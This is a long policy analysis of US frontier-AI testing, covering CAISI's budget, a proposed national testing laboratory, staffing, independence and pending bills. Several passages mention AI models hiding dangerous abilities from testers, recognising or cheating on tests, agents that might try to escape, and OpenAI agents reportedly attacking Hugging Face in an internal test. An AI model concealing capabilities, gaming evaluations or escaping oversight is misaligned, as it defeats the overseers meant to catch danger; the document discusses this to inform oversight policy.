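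The Institute for Progress has estimated what CAISI could do with more money. On about $26 million a year, it could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, write basic standards and do some research on other countries' progress, but it could do little to protect companies' technology from theft or to build AI into the standards for responding to cyber incidents. On $84 million, it could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The administration's 2027 budget request would roughly cover the $26 million version, so an ordinary budget decision could close much of the gap in basic testing. NIST's leaders could also move some money from the agency's other laboratories without waiting for Congress.

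CAISI has unusually broad support. OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, described it as "the right institutional home" for this work. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". That committee had unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need close to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure.

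A national laboratory might also add to the present confusion. Some officials complained in June that the executive order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A company with a new model may now deal with CAISI, the NSA, a Treasury clearinghouse, the Super Intelligence Force and its own auditor. If a laboratory also needed access to the model, the company's engineers would spend more time setting up tests, and there would be one more place from which someone could steal the model.

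Existing laboratories could continue to run specialist tests. NNSA already handles nuclear risks, and the Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear threats with the departments that have the expertise. On this view, CAISI needs enough staff to manage the work and enough money to pay for the laboratories' time.

These arguments are persuasive for testing that has to happen in the next year or two, because a laboratory that exists only in a bill cannot test the models due for release this winter. They are less persuasive for the parts of the proposed work that would take a decade.

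### Gaps in scale and research

CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since it announced its first agreements 21 months earlier. Five companies and several Chinese developers can easily produce more new models than that, especially if testers want to retest them after each update. The results also take time to interpret. The Institute for Progress explains that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly, guessed until something worked, or failed because the question was faulty.

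Money would fix most of that, but the research gap is harder to close because some of the tests the government needs do not exist. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the final booking is correct, but they would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so testers have to examine every step.

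A group with two evaluations to finish this month tends to postpone that sort of research. CAISI could reserve some staff for it, as NAIL's plan would, but probably not with a total staff of only 20 or 30.

Other parts of NIST study AI besides CAISI. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, but only $10 million of it was for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for full funding. The other $45 million supports work that may be useful for testing, and universities and companies do a great deal more. The Institute for Progress says that finding hidden backdoors in models is an open research problem that could occupy many more staff, but that much of the work can take place outside government.

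A national laboratory would therefore add most to research on testing where researchers need something that universities lack, such as unreleased models with their safeguards removed or classified examples of real attacks. It shouldn't try to do all the basic research. This narrower role is more convincing than the broader one that some of the proposals describe.

### Gaps in facilities and continuity

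CAISI's agreements allow classified tests, but they do not provide an isolated site for running agents that might try to escape. The weapons laboratories' closed networks are unsuitable because they hold secrets. Genesis will have powerful computers, but they are meant for scientists who need results quickly. An executive order, an auditor's report, or a few dozen more staff at CAISI would not provide a building for this work.

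An existing laboratory could host a separate test site that CAISI has a right to use, and that might be enough. Congress could fund the site without creating a new FFRDC. The site would need its own operators, and it might soon closely resemble the small pilot laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists proposed.

Most of the other arrangements could disappear quickly. Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and a later president could do the same to Executive Order 14409. The companies can abandon the accord, whose text says only that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law "over time". Genesis is well funded, but it too will need bipartisan support in Congress to last, as Gil said in November.

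Democrats will control both chambers of Congress when it meets in January. They won majorities in November of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many of them have promised to investigate AI companies, but they have not agreed on who will lead the investigations. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees. If H.R. 9363 does not become law before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

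A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not by itself solve the center's main troubles this year, which have been keeping a director in place and being allowed to publish. The White House could not simply dismiss the director and scientists of an FFRDC, because they would work for its operator. But the Commerce Department would still be the sponsor, and officials who told CAISI to stop publishing could tell the operator to stop too. Congress would have to protect by law the right to publish unclassified results, whichever organization did the testing.

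## How much would it cost, how long would it take, and could it hire the people?

A testing laboratory would cost far less than a program to build frontier models, but probably more than its supporters have budgeted. The Federation of American Scientists suggests two sizes for NAIL, the AI testing and standards laboratory it wants the Commerce Department to sponsor. The smaller, a pilot named the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Commerce already supports an FFRDC of about that size, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC.

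The Federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute instead of proposing a budget. The institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University, has roughly 700 staff and about $130 million a year, or $186,000 per person for everything, including salaries, benefits, offices and computers. The Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI was $454,000 per technical employee. At that rate, $130 million would support about 286 people, so an AI laboratory with the Software Engineering Institute's budget probably could not match its headcount.

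### The cost of using AI

The Federation expected computing for evaluations to cost millions of dollars a year. That now looks low, because AI researchers have begun to hand much of their work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, and 200 such researchers would use $120 million. A laboratory with $130 million would have $10 million left for salaries and everything else.

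| AI use per researcher per day | Per researcher per year | 200 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (OpenAI's median in mid-August 2026) | $150,000 | $30 million |
| $2,400 (the median in October) | $600,000 | $120 million |
| $23,000 (the 90th percentile in October) | $5.75 million | $1.15 billion |

The calculation assumes that the laboratory's researchers would use agents as heavily as OpenAI's do, that use would stay at October's level, and that the laboratory would pay list prices. None of these assumptions is safe. According to OpenAI, the median was a little over $600 a day in mid-August, so the estimate would have nearly quadrupled in about two months. The median also doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users use. If 20 of the 200 researchers used $23,000 a day and the rest used $2,400, the bill would be $223 million.

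Testers might need less help from AI agents than people who build models, but OpenAI's figure covers only the agents that assist researchers. A laboratory would also have to run the model it was testing, often hundreds of times on one task, and pay for those runs unless the developer provided them free. It would also need its own computers for secret work.

Doing without coding agents would save money but slow the laboratory down. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.

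Companies can also reduce the public money a laboratory needs by donating computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models.

If each researcher costs $385,000 a year before any AI use (the Institute for Progress's figure for an employee plus 10 percent for overhead), a $130 million budget would support about 130 researchers with AI use at list prices, 190 if companies charged half, and 340 if they charged nothing. On the same assumptions, a $30 million pilot could support 30 researchers at list prices, so the Federation's smaller plan looks realistic.

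Free credits would make a testing laboratory dependent on the companies whose models it was judging, and they could decline to renew. A negotiated discount would be safer. The laboratory could also use cheap Chinese models. In June 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $30 for its flagship GPT-5.5, according to R&D World (2026). But the Commerce Department has blocked DeepSeek on its devices, and a security laboratory would have good reason to distrust code written by a model it was meant to check for backdoors.

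### Founding an FFRDC

The Federation's account of the federal rules has four main steps:

1. Commerce shows that it meets the conditions for sponsoring an FFRDC. CAISI would supply the expertise to judge the new center's work.
2. Commerce publishes at least three notices over 90 days, in the Federal Register and on the government's contracting website. They describe the planned center and ask for comments.
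3. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, reviews the plan.
4. Commerce chooses an operator, probably a university or nonprofit, and signs the agreement.

None of these steps requires a new law, though a law could help. In 2002, Congress authorized the Department of Homeland Security to set up FFRDCs, and the department created its first in April 2004. In April 2008 it gave notice of a successor, and in 2009 it chose the nonprofit MITRE to run it.

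The closest precedent is the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, because Commerce sponsors it. The first notice appeared on April 22, 2013, and MITRE won the contract 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. The required 90 days of notices took up less than a fifth of that time. Choosing an operator and negotiating the contract presumably took most of the rest, so a Commerce secretary who wanted to move faster might save some time there.

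If Commerce published its first notice in January 2027 and took seventeen months to sign a contract, as it did last time, it would sign in June 2028, and the operator would still have to hire most of its researchers. In those seventeen months, a leading AI developer would release about ten frontier models at the early 2026 pace, compared with three at the 2023 pace. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023.

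The delay is a strong reason not to rely on a new FFRDC for routine testing. It matters much less for decade-long research on testing, where a new laboratory would contribute the most.

### Faster routes

A new division of an existing laboratory could skip nearly all of this, because the sponsor, operator and contract are already in place. The Energy Department could assign the work to Los Alamos or Livermore, or the Commerce Department could pay one of them to do it, as other agencies do for their own projects. OpenAI's model was running on Los Alamos's classified network seven months after OpenAI and the laboratory announced their partnership. It seems possible for a new division to run its first tests within a year, though it would have to recruit AI specialists from outside while the laboratory found it space and computers.

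Expanding CAISI would be even quicker for ordinary tests. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and giving it enough money for the job. CAISI could start spending new money as soon as Congress approved it, though civil service rules might slow its hiring.

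The Federation mentions a third source of help, a nonprofit foundation attached to NIST. Congress has authorized similar foundations for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and for energy research. A NIST foundation could raise private money and pay for fellowships, but the Federation doubts it could support technical work on the scale needed.

Commerce could expand CAISI now and publish the notices for an FFRDC at the same time. The notices cost little and do not commit the department to signing a contract.

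### What the jobs pay

Pay for most federal employees is capped at a little under $200,000 a year. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice that, and the Federation says senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that a few people earn over $30 million a year, while a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000.

| Employer | Approximate annual pay |
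|---|---|
| US civil service | Up to just under $200,000 for most staff |
| FFRDC | Set by the operator, with no civil service cap |
| UK AI Security Institute, below senior leaders | Up to $195,000 |
| AI company, new PhD | Often $400,000 |
| AI company, senior researcher | $1 million or more |

An FFRDC has more freedom to set pay than a government office, but its operator still has to recover the cost from the government. Federal rules generally limit how much of each employee's pay a contractor can charge, and the limit has been above $600,000 in recent years. An AI laboratory could therefore match a company's offer to a new PhD, but not its offer to a senior researcher. Even matching offers to new PhDs would strain the budget, since two hundred people at $400,000 would cost $80 million a year in pay alone.

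Existing FFRDCs do not appear to pay this much. The Software Engineering Institute's budget of $186,000 per person must cover salaries and all other costs, so its average salary must be well below the federal cap. The legal form allows an FFRDC to match AI industry pay but does not require it, so sponsors who want that would have to budget for it explicitly.

### What Britain has managed

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence of what a government body can do without industry pay. It started in November 2023 and is an ordinary part of DSIT, the government's science and technology department. According to DSIT, it has since tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and grown to more than 100 technical staff.

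DSIT plans to give the institute £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2029/30, eight times CAISI's appropriation. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million but did not say over how many years. If the government spread the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year.

The British institute's £60 million a year comes to as much as £600,000, or about $800,000, for each technical employee. That is more than four times the Software Engineering Institute's figure, but the comparison is rough because the British money also covers computing, nontechnical staff and perhaps some grants. The British institute's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million in grants to more than 60 outside teams. Such grants are a useful way to pay for work by people who would never join a government office.

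Britain's AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the American civil service cap, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It does this by adding a "technical allowance" to the normal civil service salary, which roughly doubles the total at some grades. The institute's *Chief Research Officer*, a job advertisement from June 2026, lists a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 for the top research job. Its *Director AISI* lists at most £162,500 for the person who runs the organization alongside the chief research officer.

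Britain's institute has recruited more than 100 technical people while paying most of them no more than CAISI could, which suggests that the pay cap is not the main reason CAISI is so small. Recruiting at that pay is somewhat easier in London, where salaries are generally lower than in San Francisco. But the institute competes with Google DeepMind, also based in London, and The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The United States should be able to attract people like Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the institute's red team and went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

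Hiring quickly seems to have mattered too. AI companies can go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission enforces fair hiring in the British government and can exempt some appointments from open competition. It first let the institute hire a small number of people this way under a "class approval", which set conditions for a whole type of job. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioral interviews. As the institute's reporting improved, the commission let it make more of these appointments, and the commission now lets other organizations make them too.

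American officials could copy this. The head of the government's personnel office is best placed to speed up CAISI's hiring, and also needs CAISI's advice because the role already includes helping to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

### Why researchers accept less

The AI Security Institute's *Careers* promises applicants access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, the chance to publish, and freedom to do research without pressure to make a product. The Federation is counting on the same appeal to attract researchers to NAIL. It notes that many leading industry researchers have been looking for university jobs at drastically lower salaries because they want more freedom in what they study.

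A government can easily lose these advantages. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that the institute took 17 days to regain access. CAISI's ban on publishing assessments must also make recruiting harder, because a researcher who would accept a large pay cut partly for the right to publish will not accept one for a job without that right.

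### Clearances and company shares

Security clearances would shrink the pool of candidates. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Not every job there needs security vetting, but the lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. American clearances normally go only to citizens, so a US laboratory could do most of its work in an unclassified building open to foreign researchers and keep a smaller cleared group for weapons and intelligence. A contractor could hire foreign researchers more easily than CAISI could, since most civil service jobs are also limited to citizens.

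Shares are a harder problem because the people who understand frontier models best often own shares in the companies that made them. Someone with a large stake in Anthropic should not evaluate its models or those of a competitor like OpenAI. Recusal would be impractical, because a tester who could not work on any leading company's models would have little to do.

The usual answer is to sell, which can be very expensive. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A $100,000 stake at the first valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the second, ignoring dilution from new shares. Hogarth said the choice was "expensive" but right.

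Few younger researchers could be as relaxed about it, and many hold shares that they cannot yet sell or would lose by leaving. Federal employees who have to sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved funds. An FFRDC's staff don't get this benefit because they work for a contractor. Congress would have to extend it to them, which would be a cheap way to remove one obstacle to hiring.

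### Keeping staff

Some of the British institute's recruits describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which implies they do not plan to stay long. The careers page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director, and in 2026 the institute advertised for a new director and a new chief research officer. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* relays a *Financial Times* report that several employees had gone on sick leave because of stress. The newspaper's sources blamed the heavy schedule of testing unreleased models and worry about how fast the technology was advancing.

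Companies are looking for the same people. Between January and September 2026, OpenAI recorded a 77 percent rise in the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment, partly because it hired more of them. An employee who burns out testing models for the government can therefore find similar work at a company for several times the pay.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They think it should avoid funding research or leading the government's adoption of AI. An American laboratory would face a similar risk, since NAIL's proposed duties already range from basic research to export controls. The laboratory could let testers work on longer research projects between releases, but with several companies each releasing a model about every 49 days, it would need at least two full testing teams before anyone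 could rotate off testing.

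## Could the laboratory stay independent, and could it stop a dangerous model?

The laboratory would test models made by companies that also hire testers away, so some of its staff may hesitate to offend a future employer. The White House or the sponsoring agency could also pressure it, and its managers would have an interest in a larger budget. Even if the laboratory resisted these influences, it could only warn about a dangerous model, because no current law gives a federal testing body the power to block a model's release.

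### Dependence on the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic give METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their models before release. According to Tech Policy Press, METR also gets computing credits from AI companies it works with, while groups without such relationships often cannot get full access. METR publishes its findings, and these ties don't make its work dishonest, but any tester that will need access again has a reason to phrase a bad result gently. Public money could replace the credits, but guaranteeing access would require a law.

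A rule from banking could partly solve the problem of future jobs. A senior examiner of a large American bank cannot work for that bank for a year after leaving the government. Federal law also restricts what former civil servants can do for a new employer, but those restrictions mostly don't cover FFRDC staff, because they work for a contractor, so the laboratory's contract would need its own rule. Barring testers from the whole industry for a year would ruin recruitment. A better rule might assign each senior tester to one company's models and bar only that company from hiring them.

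HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column about Anthropic's chief executive, argues more broadly that outside AI auditors are legally separate from Anthropic but tied to it by money and friendship. It says compulsory audits would therefore put the company's associates in charge of its competitors. The column gives little evidence that such ties have changed the result of any audit. Still, many evaluators know each other because the field is small, so a public laboratory should disclose its testers' former employers and funders.

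### Pressure from the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had told CAISI to stop publishing in June. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

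Some people think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence could help, since a warning is more useful if the president hears it. The CAISI+ proposal would have put such a link into law, with annual reports to Congress. An informal arrangement leaves no public record of who asked for what. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, but they gave no example.

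An FFRDC would still face such pressure, because its sponsor would control its tasks, budget and annual performance rating. Congress could give the laboratory's director a fixed term, although recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened the president's power to remove officials.

The weapons laboratories have a safeguard that would probably work better. By law, the secretaries of energy and defense must pass the laboratory directors' annual assessments to the president unchanged. They can attach comments, and the president then sends everything to Congress. A similar rule for AI would prevent officials from quietly rewriting a finding, though they could still ignore it.

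### The laboratory's own interests

A laboratory that tests for danger may get more money when AI looks more dangerous. It could also gain by taking on new work, which is how FFRDCs drift from their original missions. The Federation of American Scientists mentions past concerns about how openly agencies assess the alternatives before they renew an FFRDC's contract. An AI laboratory would make this problem worse if its sponsor depended on it for nearly all technical advice, because the sponsor would then rely on the laboratory's own advice about whether it was still needed.

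The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create this conflict. The secretary of energy would run the testing program and also tell Congress each year whether federal oversight needed a new agency or more money. An outside body such as the National Academies could answer that question with less self-interest.

The sponsor could also supervise too closely. The Energy Department's tighter oversight of its laboratories led to the complaints of micromanagement described earlier. A reasonable compromise would be to let the laboratory make daily research decisions and have outsiders review its results before each renewal. The reviewers would also compare the laboratory with at least one other way of doing the work.

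### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and in 1954 it let private companies own nuclear reactors. From then on, the commission had to both promote the new industry and protect the public from it. The division that developed reactors controlled the money for research on reactor safety.

In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho ran small-scale tests of the system meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. Much of the water escaped without reaching the simulated core. At hearings that began in 1972, the public learned that experts at the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories had doubts about emergency cooling that the commission had not disclosed.

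Livermore had a similar dispute. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who studied radiation there for the commission, calculated that about 16,000 more Americans a year would die of cancer if everyone received the permitted dose. Many experts rejected the estimate. Gofman and Tamplin later said that the commission had punished them by cutting their staff and funds. Whether or not their estimate was right, they were badly placed to criticize the commission, because it promoted nuclear power and also controlled their budgets.

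Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in a 1974 law that took effect in January 1975. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety rules, and a separate agency took over the research and the weapons laboratories, which passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress also gave the regulator its own research office. The regulator would have to judge the Energy Department's plans for a nuclear waste site, and many national laboratories already worked for that department, so in 1987 the regulator set up a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) to study nuclear waste.

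The Energy Department would be in much the same position as the old Atomic Energy Commission if it gained the power to block AI models while also running the Genesis Mission. The Commerce Department has a milder conflict because it promotes American exports. Separating regulation from promotion does not guarantee a good regulator. Critics have accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both of being too close to the industry and of making reactors too slow and expensive to build. But its officials are not also responsible for promoting the reactors they regulate.

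### Could two laboratories check each other?

Either Los Alamos or Livermore is responsible for the nuclear part of each type of American warhead. A team at the other laboratory assesses the warhead independently each year, using simulation codes that its own physicists wrote. If the laboratories disagree, they have to find out whether the cause is the weapon, the data or one of the codes. Before signing the annual judgment, each director also appoints experts from outside the project to challenge the work.

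Two AI laboratories could do something similar by testing the same model for the same danger with questions they had written separately. This would help less if they tended to make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory misses a dangerous ability 20 percent of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04).

Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases the model hides the ability so well that no one would find it. Each laboratory then has to miss about 11 percent of the remaining cases to reach the same 20 percent overall. The chance that both miss the ability is now:

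0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11

The second laboratory cuts the misses by almost half, which is useful but much less than the fivefold improvement in the first calculation. AI testers often use the same published benchmarks and similar software, so the second calculation is probably more realistic. The laboratories would have to agree on which danger to test for without showing each other their test questions.

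Double testing also has drawbacks. If either laboratory can delay a model by raising an alarm, there will be more false alarms. When the tests require model weights, two sites will have to guard them. To save money, the second laboratory could check the first one's records and repeat the full test only for models close to a danger threshold. Los Alamos and Livermore could do this for nuclear weapons, and CAISI could work with Britain's AI Security Institute on most other subjects.

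### What to publish and what to keep secret

The government's current review of frontier models is almost entirely secret. According to CBS News, neither officials nor companies have to release the results or even say whether a company took part. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends this secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyberattack and defense capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

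That is a good reason to hide what testers learn about hacking, but it doesn't explain why the rules should be secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the government published the strength of encryption that would bring a product under the rules but kept its methods for assessing products classified. De Mooy suggests publishing the abilities or amount of computing that would trigger a review of an AI model, so that a company could tell whether it was covered without seeing the test.

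A laboratory could publish the name of each model it tested, the dates, the dangers it looked for and how much access it had. It would withhold the test questions, working jailbreaks, weapons information and any unfixed software flaws. It could usually publish whether a model had crossed a threshold, but if it announced that a model had unusual knowledge of warheads, spies would know which weights to steal. The laboratory could report such a finding to Congress in secret and publish it after the company had added safeguards.

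The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Mark Warner, would let outside researchers use a government testbed but limit what they could publish, to protect classified or "proprietary" information. A company could call almost any embarrassing result proprietary, so a law should limit the exception for proprietary information to genuine trade secrets and let someone other than the company decide what counts.

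### Advice without power

The staff of an FFRDC could not block a model even if Congress wanted them to act as regulators, because federal rules reserve such decisions for government officials. The laboratory would test the model and report its results, and an official would decide what to do. No official is currently clearly responsible for that decision. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) found it unclear what legal authority would let the president require testing, though existing powers would support a voluntary system.

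Even so, the government has already taken a model off the market. In June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from everyone, according to the legal research group LawAI, which calls this "de facto licensing". The shutdown lasted 19 days, by De Mooy's count. Congress wrote export controls to keep technology away from foreigners, and they don't set out how to judge whether a model is safe for Americans, so a developer cannot know in advance what would satisfy officials.

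Congress could give the laboratory more influence without letting anyone block a model. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, cannot make safety rules. But when it sends the Department of Transportation a recommendation, the department must answer in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. Requiring AI companies to answer the laboratory's warnings in the same way, perhaps within a week, would make those warnings harder to ignore, but it would do little to stop a company that was willing to defend a bad decision in public.

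### Bills that would require testing

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the code, training data and weights. Anyone who broke these rules would pay at least $1 million a day and could not release the model.

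Despite the ban on release, a developer could release a model that had done terribly, as long as it kept cooperating. It would only get a report on the risks. The ban also covers only release outside the company, so a developer could keep using a dangerous model for its own research. The definitions are also very broad. A model that merely disobeys an instruction counts as a "loss-of-control scenario", and every frontier model probably does that sometimes.

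The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, the department would have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including possible nationalization of AI development. The testing bill could therefore lead toward the state project that many supporters of a laboratory want to avoid. The bill provides no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025). It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action.

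Warner's July 2026 bill would give the testing to the NSA. A developer would have to provide access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A new board at NIST would decide which abilities pose a serious risk. The NSA would offer guidance after its tests, but the developer could ignore it.

A developer that failed to provide access on time would get seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. Otherwise it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day until it had the NSA's guidance. The testing section sets no deadline for that guidance, so delays at the agency could increase the fine. The section also has no rule for deleting the weights. Another passage would have the NSA use resources set up under Biden's rescinded executive order on AI. These problems would be easy to fix.

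The minimum fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million over a year, or about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion valuation that, according to HotAir, investors gave Anthropic in its November share offering. At $100,000 a day, the total would be $36.5 million. Courts could impose larger fines under either bill, and a company would have other reasons to obey the law, but a firm that expected billions from an early release might choose to pay the fines.

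The ATOMIC Act, from Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California, is a narrower bill. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the Energy Department's laboratories would test models for nuclear risks before release. The bill would cover developers that had spent $2 billion on AI in five years or trained very large models. The risks include a model helping someone get nuclear material, producing secret weapons data, or behaving deceptively in matters involving nuclear sites. Researchers would also plan how to reduce the dangers they found. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said, "That's not putting guardrails on it," and described the bill as research.

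Of the bills, this one best fits the weapons laboratories' expertise. It would give a legal basis to the tests NNSA already runs on AI models for nuclear risks, without asking nuclear physicists to judge risks outside their field, such as deception. It would not cover biology or most cyberattacks, and it seems to let the company decide whether to release a model.

### Plans with a power to block

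The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, goes further than the other bills. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

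With that exception, the law's strength would depend partly on the testers' budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of another plan, in which CAISI would have to test every model but could not block any, and developers could release a model if testing ran late. Suppose companies submit five models a month and the testers can finish two. Three are released untested, perhaps including the most dangerous, because it takes the longest to study. The testers could start with the riskiest models, and the law could pause the deadline when a company was slow to provide access.

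*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline from November, would have the national laboratories work with NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. This system is based on how the Energy Department classifies nuclear facilities and health officials classify biological laboratories. Examiners inside the AI companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

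This approach has an advantage over a single test before release, because a company would know early what protections a more capable model needed. But a nuclear facility's hazard category depends largely on how much dangerous material it holds, which inspectors can measure. AI testers would have to infer a model's hazard level from tests that it might recognize or cheat on.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for the strongest powers of any of these plans short of a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". Government agencies or outside organizations they license would run the tests. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, an approach based on bank supervision. A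 company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could use a much more capable model to help build the next one.

To pace AI development, an agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the protections required at each. It could block the training or use of a model that was too capable for its protections, including use inside the company that built it. Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late.

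Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of this. It plans to try a 14-day wait and has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It already works with evaluators inside the company. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their secrets. He supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they have "teeth" yet, since a company could comply on paper without changing much.

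Anthropic has lobbied for weaker government powers over AI models than its chief executive's November 30 essay proposes. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that the company had shared with members of Congress by early November. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The danger would have to be foreseeable and close, and large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The essay would let an agency act before a disaster was close. Congress should ask Anthropic which version it supports.

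| Proposal | Who would test | What could happen to a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department | The company gets a report and can still release it |
| Warner bill (July 2026) | NSA | The NSA gives voluntary guidance |
| ATOMIC Act (August 2026) | Energy Department laboratories | Researchers suggest ways to reduce the risk |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | NSA | The company must generally follow the NSA's recommendations, unless the review runs late |
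| Safety and Security Framework (November 2026) | Examiners inside companies | It needs the safeguards set for its hazard level |
| Anthropic's draft bill (by November 2026) | Companies and registered outside evaluators | Commerce can ask a judge to halt it |
| Amodei's principles (November 30, 2026) | Agencies or licensed outsiders | An agency can block its training, internal use or release |

The safest arrangement for a testing laboratory would probably be to let a Commerce Department official order a short delay and require a court to approve a longer one. The laboratory would supply evidence to both but have no vote, so its scientists could report a worrying but uncertain result without deciding whether a company could release its product.

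### Would it cause too much delay?

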